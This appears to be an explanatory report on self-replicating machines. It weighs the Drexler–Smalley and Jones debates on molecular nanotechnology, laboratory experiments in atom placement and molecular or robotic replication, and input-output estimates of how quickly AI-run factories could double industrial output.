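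Drexler replied that no one had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions need only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. The ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, already joins molecules in a programmed order without a finger for every atom. The fat fingers argument therefore does not prove that assemblers are impossible.

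Stickiness is a constraint, but a tool can release its cargo if the workpiece binds it more tightly than the tool does. Drexler's example, which Baum's article illustrates, is a tool that holds a small group of carbon atoms by a double bond. The tool pushes the group into a reactive spot on the workpiece, where it bonds. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees then breaks half of the double bond, and pulling it away breaks the other half. A design like this counters Smalley's claim that the problem is fundamental, although each reaction needs its own solution.

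Smalley then took up Drexler's comparison with enzymes and ribosomes. He agreed that they do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. He argued that a machine that did the same without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, while chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do the work of a solvent.

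The claim that controlled synthesis requires water was too strong. Industry already made silicon crystals and diamond films without water, from melts or hot gases. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But nobody had shown that a dry machine could be as selective as an enzyme.

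Smalley's best argument, in his last letter, is that a robot arm controls only a molecule's position and angle, whereas the course of a reaction depends on how all the atoms involved move. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing a different product in such cases. Smalley saw no reason to believe that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

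Drexler had pointed out that controlling position prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they are needed. This is an advantage over mixing chemicals in a flask, but it doesn't guarantee that the right molecules will react as intended when they meet. Only tests of many reactions could show how many work under positional control. A self-replicating factory would need enough of them to make all its own parts, which is the closure problem in chemical form. None of the specialists GiveWell interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology is feasible.

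### Jones's case for soft machines

The British physicist Richard Jones accepted that Drexler's machines break no physical law, but in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) he called rigid machines the approach "least likely to deliver results". At this scale, water resists motion like treacle, molecules constantly bombard anything in it (Brownian motion), and surfaces stick together. Rigid machines would have to resist these effects, while living cells exploit them. A cell's molecules meet through random motion, surface forces help them assemble themselves, and its motors work by changing shape.

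Drexler argued that if evolution could build nanomachines from soft proteins, engineers working with diamond should do much better. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones replied that biology proves advanced nanotechnology is possible but doesn't support the mechanical approach to it. Cells don't contain scaled-down versions of ordinary machinery, so their success isn't evidence that such machinery would work.

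A desktop factory could avoid the water by working in a sealed vacuum, but Jones (2005) pointed out in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* that heat would still shake the parts. *Nanosystems* calculates the wobble at the tip of an arm, but in a real machine the supports would wobble too. If an arm with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre stands on an equally stiff mounting, the combined stiffness is 10, and the table above shows that the chance of an error rises from 4 in a trillion to 1 in a million.

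Jones had other doubts about the parts. Atoms on a clean surface often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters grow a coating like graphite, so a gear might not keep its designed shape. Where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The book gives only rough outlines of an electric motor and of the valve that would let chosen molecules into the vacuum while keeping out water and oxygen almost perfectly. Biological pumps are much less selective, and Jones argued that they work only because they are flexible.

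One reply, in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, is that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't rule out precise placement. But the machinery that steadies a microscope's tip is much larger and heavier than the tip, whereas in a nanofactory the steadying machinery would be almost as small as the tool.

Cooling the factory would also help by reducing vibrations. In a 2008 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, Jones argued that machines limited to vacuum and low temperatures would have almost no economic importance. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov disagreed in the comments on Jones (2008), *Coming soon (or not)*, because he thought an automated solar-cell factory would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Jones answered that such processes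 are very expensive, and that the cheaper liquid nitrogen would only halve the vibrations.

But halving them may help a lot. In the simple model above, cooling an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would cut its errors from 1 in a million to fewer than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. Cold factories could also make products for use at room temperature, so Anissimov was more convincing about factories. Jones's point is much stronger for machines that have to work inside the body.

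Jones presented the challenges as research problems. He wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies. In the later interview, which the Foresight Institute also published, he reported some progress on surfaces, thermal noise and friction until about 2008, when the simulation work seemed to stop. He knew of no progress on the motor or the valve.

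### Whether the path exists and how long it is

The arguments so far mostly concern whether physics permits such machines. The claims that existing tools could lead to them, and that the path is short, need separate evidence.

At the request of Congress, a US National Research Council committee examined whether things could feasibly be built by molecular self-assembly, and extended the question to factories like Drexler's. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many key ideas lacked experimental demonstrations. It also concluded that the speed, error rates and energy efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best research path couldn't be predicted either. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to things people could build.

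The evidence on the physics somewhat favours Drexler. Smalley's objections don't prove that molecular manufacturing is impossible, and most of the people GiveWell interviewed found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. But that is a much weaker claim than that a factory could copy itself in three hours. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with probe microscopes, expected atomically precise manufacturing to work with only a limited range of materials. The problems Jones feared with surfaces, friction, motors and valves could each rule out a particular design or make it far slower, while leaving other designs possible.

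The case is weaker on how to build the first machines. As the National Research Council pointed out, calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it, and the tools that would build the first parts don't exist. Freitas favours starting with probe microscopes. Drexler prefers to start with protein or DNA machines that assemble themselves in water, then use them to build stiffer machines with better control. Jones objects that Drexler's route means moving between two incompatible environments and two incompatible ways of designing machines. He wrote that he didn't see how this could happen and asked for a concrete proposal.

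Claims that molecular manufacturing could arrive soon have the least support. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a powerful version might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on the route. The other specialists expected it to take longer. In 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggested that the first molecular assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. The first automatic mechanical replicator had come 45 years after the first hand-operated one, and the book assumed the same gap for microscopic replicators. Nobody had built an assembler by 2019. One precedent is a weak basis for a date, though the book also warned that the schedule depended heavily on funding.

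The National Research Council extrapolated that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. That is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045, but the extrapolation covers patterns on a flat surface, not machines that build solid objects. The committee also warned that silicon transistors wouldn't work at that size, which could remove the reason to pay for the research.

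AI has improved some of the tools for testing the physics and for finding a way to build the machines. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators reported working enzymes designed from scratch with the help of AI. Better protein design could ease the first stage of Drexler's route, though not the later move from wet proteins to dry diamond. Also in 2025, Meta and its partners released more than 100 million quantum-chemistry calculations for training AI models that simulate molecules. Such models can handle far more atoms than direct calculation can, which should reduce the computing needed for the studies of surfaces, friction and thermal noise that Jones wanted. Neither advance answers his objections or shows that the path is short. A favourable simulation would be a good reason to try making a part, but only an experiment could show whether the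 part could be made and would keep its shape.

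## Laboratory experiments on replication and atomic assembly

Experimenters have started to build structures atom by atom, though only very small ones. Others have made systems that copy themselves, from strands of DNA to plastic 3D printers. Nobody has built a system that does both. The microscopes that place atoms can't copy themselves, and the systems that copy themselves need complicated parts made by something else.

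### Placing atoms with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can show single atoms. The tip can also move them. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported dragging 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel to spell the company's name. Xenon binds only weakly to nickel, so moving the atoms didn't require making or breaking strong bonds.

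Experimenters later used microscope tips to break and form chemical bonds. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out a whole reaction with a tip, cutting the iodine off two molecules with electric current, pulling the remaining pieces together and joining them. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used force alone to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. But experimenters rarely knew how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged, which made such reactions hard to repeat.

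Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by swapping the roles of the microscope's tip and sample. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Their probe is a silicon chip with a flat top tens of nanometres wide, and tall molecules stand on the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe. Building happens when a molecule reacts with the probe, and a fresh molecule nearby can then be used to check the result.

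The molecule is a small cage with three legs and two carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. A higher voltage knocks off the iodine and leaves a very reactive end. The operator lines this end up with a target atom, sets the voltage to zero, and moves the probe and molecule together in steps of 50 picometres (about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond), taking an image after each step. Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

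Construction also requires adding atoms, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did with the same type of molecule in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive site, then pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against it. When they pulled the molecule away, its bond to the pair broke and the pair stayed on the silicon. They could then place a second pair beside the first and lengthen each into a chain of four carbon atoms.

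| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93 percent |
| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 percent |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92 percent |
| Lengthen the other | 27 of 32 | 84 percent |

Multiplying the yields gives about a 70 percent chance of completing all four steps without an error. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Finished pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

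Smalley doubted that more than a very short list of reactions would work under mechanical control. These results lengthen that list, but their details support both Smalley and Drexler. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. As Smalley said, pushing molecules together does tend to give mixed results. But remedies of the sort Drexler had proposed made the reactions more reliable. Preparing the surface raised the yield to 93 percent, and changing one atom in the molecule from germanium to carbon made it remove silicon every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin (the temperature of liquid nitrogen).

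Having no failures in 163 attempts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent. Blue and colleagues used the improved molecule to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. They also corrected a mistake by picking up a stray atom, and that ability may matter more in the long run than the lack of failures. The company has kept the underlying data private, and the evidence for what each structure is comes largely from how well its image matches a simulation. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers.

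### From 18 atoms to a gram

IBM's xenon letters reportedly took 22 hours. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms and a gram of carbon about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The following times are based on rounding both figures down to 10<sup>22</sup> and counting one atom per movement.

| Speed of one machine | Time to place 10<sup>22</sup> atoms | Machines needed to do it in a day |
|---|---|---|
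| 35 atoms in 22 hours | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> years | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1 atom a second | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> years | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 1 million atoms a second | 300 million years | 10<sup>11</sup> |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. One atom a second overstates the speed of the Canadian method, which needs several images for every placement. Even at a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler calculated, a single machine would be too slow to make anything large enough to hold. That would take about 100 billion machines, which is why proposals for molecular manufacturing depend so heavily on self-replication. One machine would reach that number after 37 doublings.

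Automation should close some of the gap. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) calls slow fabrication and the need for expert operators fundamental problems and recommends automation. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an AI system that finds molecules in the microscope's image, chooses how to move each one and plans its path. The system built an artificial version of graphene's honeycomb lattice. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes another technique, which moves whole columns of atoms within an existing crystal but doesn't build a new object.

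The error rate would have to fall even further. Building Drexler's billion-atom replicator from carbon pairs would take 500 million placements. To have an even chance of no errors, only about one placement in 700 million could fail. About one in 15 failed in the experiments on prepared silicon. A practical machine would therefore have to find and repair its mistakes, or tolerate many of them.

A self-replicating machine would also have to reload its tools. In the Canadian experiments, chemists made every tool molecule in advance, and the operator used each one to place a single pair of carbon atoms before moving on to a new one.

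### Molecules that copy and molecules that build

Chemists can work with enormous numbers of molecules at once, but they struggle to get the molecules to do anything complicated.

The earliest artificial replicators were short pieces of DNA. According to the review *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, Günter von Kiedrowski's group made the first that needed no enzymes. A strand six letters long held two three-letter pieces side by side until they joined into another six-letter strand. But the two long strands then tended to stay stuck together, and a stuck strand can't copy anything. If most of the strands are in pairs, the number of free ones is proportional to the square root of the total *T*, so

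d*T*/d*t* = *k*√*T*

and *T* eventually grows as the square of time. Ten times as long gives about a hundred times as many strands, far fewer than exponential growth would.

A laboratory can separate the copies by heating them. Wang, Sha and colleagues (2011) used a row of seven DNA tiles to assemble a matching row, then used that row to assemble a copy of the original. Their colleague Nadrian Seeman acknowledged in Foresight Institute's *Self-replication achieved using structural DNA nanotechnology* that these two generations required several rounds of chemical treatment and heating.

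Later versions use DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. The parent is a pair of cross-shaped tiles. When the liquid cools, loose tiles line up against the pair, ultraviolet light bonds them to each other, and warming releases them as a new pair. *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (2017) reports more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles, or 1.9 copies per parent per cycle. In *An enzyme-based approach for highly efficient self-replication of DNA origami dimers* (2025), Zhang, Sha and Chaikin replaced the light with an enzyme and multiplied their pairs 2 million times in 12 hours. The pairs doubled every 34 minutes, not much slower than bacteria.

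The copies can also mutate. In *Mutations in artificial self-replicating tiles* (2021), Zhou, Sha and colleagues supplied four kinds of tile (A, B, C and D) but only AB pairs as parents. They altered the tiles' sticky ends so that each position had a 16 percent chance of attracting the wrong tile. Mixed pairs couldn't bond, so a mutant needed two errors together, and CD pairs made up 0.16² / (0.16² + 0.84²), or about 3.5 percent, of the offspring. When CD pairs could copy themselves faster than AB pairs, they overtook them after about five cycles. Pairs also formed without a parent, at an estimated rate of 0.0007 per loose tile per cycle, but these couldn't copy themselves.

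This is real inheritance and selection, but the parent passes on only a single bit of information, which is whether the tiles pair as AB or CD. The thousands of DNA letters in each tile were all in place before the copying started. People also had to add fresh tiles after every cycle and control the temperature. Poulton (2019), in *The Problem With Copying*, called another experiment with these tiles impressive but still short of a fully autonomous replicator that could evolve.

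Larger DNA patterns contain more errors. In *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004) designed tiles that followed a simple rule as they assembled, so that the growing crystal computed a fractal pattern. Between 1 and 10 percent of the tiles attached incorrectly, and error-free patches contained 100 to 200 tiles.

Other molecular machines assemble a product in sequence without copying themselves. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described a ring that slides along a track carrying three amino acids. Each amino acid blocks the ring until the ring picks it up and adds it to a growing chain, so the order on the track sets the order in the product. Making the three bonds took about 36 hours, while a ribosome makes more than ten a second. But about 10<sup>18</sup> of the machines worked at the same time, and if all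 of them finished, they made roughly 20 trillion bonds a second in total, far more than any probe microscope makes. The chemists had to build every track with its amino acids already in order, and each machine worked only once.

Seeman's group had built something closer to an assembly line in 2010. A DNA walker passed three stations, each of which could transfer a gold particle to it or not, so eight products were possible. The researchers drove every step by adding more DNA.

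AI has helped most with designing the parts. RFdiffusion, a program that David Baker's laboratory described in 2023, can design proteins that assemble themselves into rings and cages. In 2024 the laboratory reported a set of standard protein blocks with straight, regular shapes, which let a designer enlarge a structure by lengthening its blocks. RFdiffusion only produces designs, and living bacteria make the actual proteins.

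### Printers, cubes and frog cells

RepRap is a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005. Early versions printed about half of their parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner had to buy the motors, electronics, heated nozzle, metal rods and plastic filament, and assemble the machine. In May 2008, a RepRap built with parts printed by another RepRap printed the first part for a third machine within minutes of being assembled.

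In 2011 the RepRap project estimated that people had made about 4,500 of its printers in two and a half years. That equals 12 doublings from a single printer, or one every two and a half months, although some owners got their parts from elsewhere. People also decided when to make another printer, checked the parts and threw away the bad ones. RepRap spread quickly because what the printers couldn't make was cheap and easy to get.

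Some robots can do the assembly that RepRap leaves to people, but they need parts that are much closer to finished. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four 10-centimetre cubes, each with a motor, computer chip and electromagnets. The tower bent over, picked up cubes from fixed supply points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People restocked the supply points, and the base provided the power. In the same year, Saul Griffith and colleagues let electronic tiles drift at random on an air table, where a string of five tiles latched on to the right ones and rejected the wrong ones until it had copied itself.

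In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a more practical version, in which robots use one set of standard blocks to build structures, more robots and larger robots, and software plans the work. Whether it's worth making more robots first depends on the size of the job. The robots don't make the motors and electronics, which come already installed in the blocks.

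The best-known recent replicators are xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues let stem cells from frog embryos form balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. They put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls moved, they pushed some loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into swimming balls within five days. The researchers then moved these offspring to a new dish with more loose cells. Dishes without parent balls produced no offspring.

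Each round took a week, and replication soon stopped. Four of five trials produced one new generation, and the other produced two. The offspring got smaller each time until they could no longer swim. Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies and selects designs, to find a better shape for the parents in simulation. The result was a C shape. Real C-shaped parents made larger offspring, and replication lasted three generations on average and four at most.

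But the offspring of the C-shaped parents were balls. The improvement wasn't inherited, so it faded, and in this important respect xenobots are weaker replicators than the DNA tiles. The parents also only swept loose cells into piles. The cells then stuck together, grew hairs and organised themselves without instructions from the parents.

### Who made the parts

The bacterium in the last row of the table is *Escherichia coli*, growing on sugar and mineral salts.

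| System | What it copied or built | Supplied ready-made | Generations | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon on silicon | Patterns of up to 18 atoms | Tool molecules, prepared probe | None | No rate given | 3 to 16 percent per step |
| Leigh's molecular machine | Chain of three amino acids | Loaded track | None | 12 hours per bond | No wrong order reported |
| DNA origami pairs | The pairing of two tiles | Folded tiles | Up to 24 cycles | Doubling in 34 minutes at best | 3.5 percent, by design |
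| RepRap | About half its parts | Motors, electronics, metal parts, filament, assembly | Several, with human help | Months per doubling | People reject bad parts |
| Cornell cubes | Tower of four cubes | Finished cubes, power | One | 2.5 minutes | No rate given |
| Xenobots | Swimming ball of cells | Living cells | One to four | One week | Offspring shrink |
| Bacterium | The whole cell | Sugar, mineral salts | Over 75,000 in one experiment | About an hour | About one mutation per 1,000 copies |

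The DNA tiles, cubes and xenobots copied only an arrangement of prepared parts. Their closure, the share of their own needs that they can supply, is therefore close to zero. They correspond to the first stage of the NASA team's plan, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished components. RepRap does not assemble itself, but it does part of the third stage by shaping its own parts from bought material. Neither RepRap nor the cube robots make motors or chips, so a machine that combined RepRap's printing with the cube robots' assembly would still need those parts from outside.

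A few experiments have started from simpler parts. Ershova, Minev and colleagues (2023), in *Enzyme-Free Exponential Amplification via Growth and Scission of Crisscross Ribbons*, used single strands of DNA rather than folded tiles. The strands joined the ends of a growing ribbon, and breaking the ribbon created new ends for more strands to join. The DNA in *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* goes further by encoding two of the proteins that copy it, but researchers still have to supply the ribosomes, dozens of other proteins and the building blocks of DNA. No artificial system in the table came close to making all its parts from raw materials.

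Living cells show that complete material closure is physically possible at room temperature, in a machine weighing about a trillionth of a gram. *E. coli* makes its own proteins, membranes and DNA from sugar and salts, and photosynthetic bacteria need only carbon dioxide, water, light and minerals. A self-replicating cell can also have fairly few kinds of parts. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium that could grow and divide with only 473 genes, though in a rich broth that supplied many of the chemicals other bacteria make for themselves. The researchers had synthesised its genome but put it into an existing cell, which provided the first ribosomes and membrane.

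This proof means that industry already uses self-replicating machines. Drug companies grow bacteria and yeast by the tonne to make insulin and other proteins, and they need only a small sample from an old tank to start a new one, although people still have to build the tanks. As Jones argued about Drexler's designs, the proof doesn't carry over to rigid machines. It also doesn't cover a factory made of steel and silicon.

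## Industrial statistics: how fast automated factories could copy themselves

Industry as a whole is the nearest thing to a self-replicating factory of steel and silicon, although people do much of the work. If robots and AI did that work instead, the speed of copying would depend on how long industry's equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment. Official statistics contain most of the figures needed to calculate that time.

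### Two quick estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a rough first attempt to estimate how fast automated factories could copy themselves in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI program straight away but would need years to build millions of robots.

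Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising each one. Better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, nanotechnology makes the machines far smaller and faster. The tenfold gain looks too high because it assumes that the manual workforce could double. As a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out, manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

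Davidson and Hadshar estimated how fast robot factories could multiply by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories needed about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce their own worth. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, an error that doesn't affect their ratio.) If new equipment went to work immediately, growth would compound continuously at 48% a year, and doubling would take 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar use the simpler figure of two years, then cut it to a year or less because they expect AI managers to make factories much more productive.

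This calculation leaves out wear and tear and the need to double the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. About half the cost of making equipment is human labour. Davidson and Hadshar think that running the factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots.

Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the average pace would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because a factory normally makes robots for many years. A robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories just as often. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI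 would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

They conclude in one passage that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year" and in another that they would take "a few years". Either would be much faster than the latest doubling in the number of robots worldwide, which took six years.

### Learning curves and fruit flies

Growth might then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as industry makes more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can double the number of robots in half the time. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, production had to double one to ten times to halve the cost. They guess that robots would take one to five doublings.

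Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so this hyperbolic growth has to break down at some point. The limit would be two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and ten years if it halved after every five.

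The evidence for these curves is mixed. The figures of three doublings for the whole economy and 0.2 for Moore's Law both come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than production. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* noted that chip costs typically fall by 20 to 30 percent when production doubles, so halving them takes two or three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots.

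They also extended the curves until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for about a billion times as many humanoids as industry has ever built. By then the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. Doubling in less than a second is absurd, so learning curves can't be used to estimate the maximum speed of replication.

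Davidson and Hadshar instead base their limit on animals, taking days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double their numbers. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that let them do fairly complicated things. Another commenter asked why this should be a limit, since evolution need not have found the fastest possible replicator. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double that quickly, but considers the comparison "weak evidence" about AI because the answer depends on which animal one picks.

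Doubling times among living things range from minutes to years. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, report that *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes on rich food and that the fastest known bacterium takes about ten. Some bacteria in the deep-sea crust take years because they have so little energy. Chemistry also limits how fast cells can double. A fast-growing cell mostly has to remake its ribosomes, whose proteins contain about 7,400 links between amino acids. At the fastest known rate, 20 links a second, a ribosome needs about six minutes to make that many.

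This limit applies to protein machinery and is weak evidence about robots. Laboratory flies and rats also get ready-made food, while a factory has to start with ore.

### What an input-output table contains

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did a far more detailed calculation in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables have a row and a column for every industry and show how much each industry buys from every other. For example, the column for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machinery maintenance goes into a dollar of aluminium.

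Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

The latest detailed US tables describe 2017. Binder used 398 industries and added figures for the buildings and equipment each one owns and how quickly they wear out. Private industry owned about $27 trillion of buildings and equipment, and the roads, water systems and public power stations it relies on brought the total to about $34 trillion.

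### The fastest rate of copying

Von Neumann, who proved that a machine can copy itself, also worked out how fast an economy can copy itself. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a textbook version of this work, describes an economy as a set of goods and activities. Each activity uses up fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of others. The task is to find the mix of activities that lets everything grow together as fast as possible.

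In a simple example, robots do all the work in two industries. A machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine works makes one new machine a year from 2 tonnes of steel. An economy with 150 machines grows fastest with 50 in the steelworks and 100 in the machine works. The 50 make 200 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the 100 to build 100 new machines. The economy grows at 100/150, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about a year.

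If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 15 of the new ones are replacements. That leaves 85 to add to the total, so the growth rate falls to 0.57 per year and doubling takes 1.2 years.

The economy grows more slowly under any other arrangement. With 135 machines in the steelworks and 15 in the machine works, steel piles up unused and the economy builds only 15 machines a year. Those only replace the machines that wear out, so the economy doesn't grow until it moves new machines into the machine works.

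For any number of industries, the equation is

**x** = *A***x** + *D***x** + *gB***x**

where **x** lists the yearly output of each industry. The table *A* gives the materials that each unit of output uses up, *D* the equipment that has to be replaced and *B* the equipment that has to be in place. Everything left over becomes new equipment, and *g* is the growth rate. The largest *g* that solves the equation is the fastest rate at which the economy can reproduce itself.

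### The results for the United States

Binder assumed that machines do all the work and that technology doesn't otherwise improve. Each row of the table adds one cost to the row above. The last column uses plants' own estimates of the output they could reach in a national emergency, running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth per year at present hours | Doubling time | Growth per year at emergency hours | Doubling time |
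|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing make surprisingly little difference. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, which it could earn back in six weeks at $30 an hour. Binder also assumes that matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure, so one server in a data centre replaces about 130 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and workers needed ten times as much computing, the rate at emergency hours would drop from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder's later article calls the effect of such increases insignificant, but they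 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

Construction delays matter because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month average wait means that a building takes about a year to complete, which is realistic in some places. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

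The last row depends on how much people choose to invest rather than consume now. Binder's figure comes from a standard economic model of saving, and competition between companies or countries could push investment higher. Even without that, 0.32 a year compounds to annual growth of about 38 percent, above the 30 percent that economists call explosive growth.

Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and present hours, a coarser version of the calculation gives 0.39 a year for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. Binder's rates are also close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but this is weak confirmation, because Binder was one of the people who suggested their method of comparing output with capital.

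Binder's doubling times are close to the one year that NASA's team assumed for its lunar factory, but they describe a replicator the size of a national economy. At that scale there is no need to list every part, because the tables already cover the suppliers and their suppliers. However, the calculation treats the United States as closed to trade, so the country would have to make everything it now imports.

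Binder uses today's production methods and price of computing, so these rates do not depend on nanotechnology or Moore's Law. They do assume AI that can do the work, which cheaper chips might help people develop.

### Starting from today's economy

The rates in the table assume the best mix of industries. Today's economy is closer to the badly arranged one, with too many machines in the steelworks. Machinery makes up 1 percent of US output and construction 5 percent. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent and construction 20 percent.

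The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of the country's income into automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. If that share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. At only 0.1 percent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the factories soon reinvest more than investors put in.

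A fuller model with 71 industries keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes years because it already makes up a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment. Even if plants run at emergency hours and new equipment starts work at once, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. If half of all output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

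In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are operating after about four years. Denain and Rivière estimated production from the supply of parts and got broadly similar numbers. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which slow a motor down and give it more force. The world's entire supply, if redirected, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year three years after a sudden surge in demand. Their estimate assumes that people run the factories without help from the new robots.

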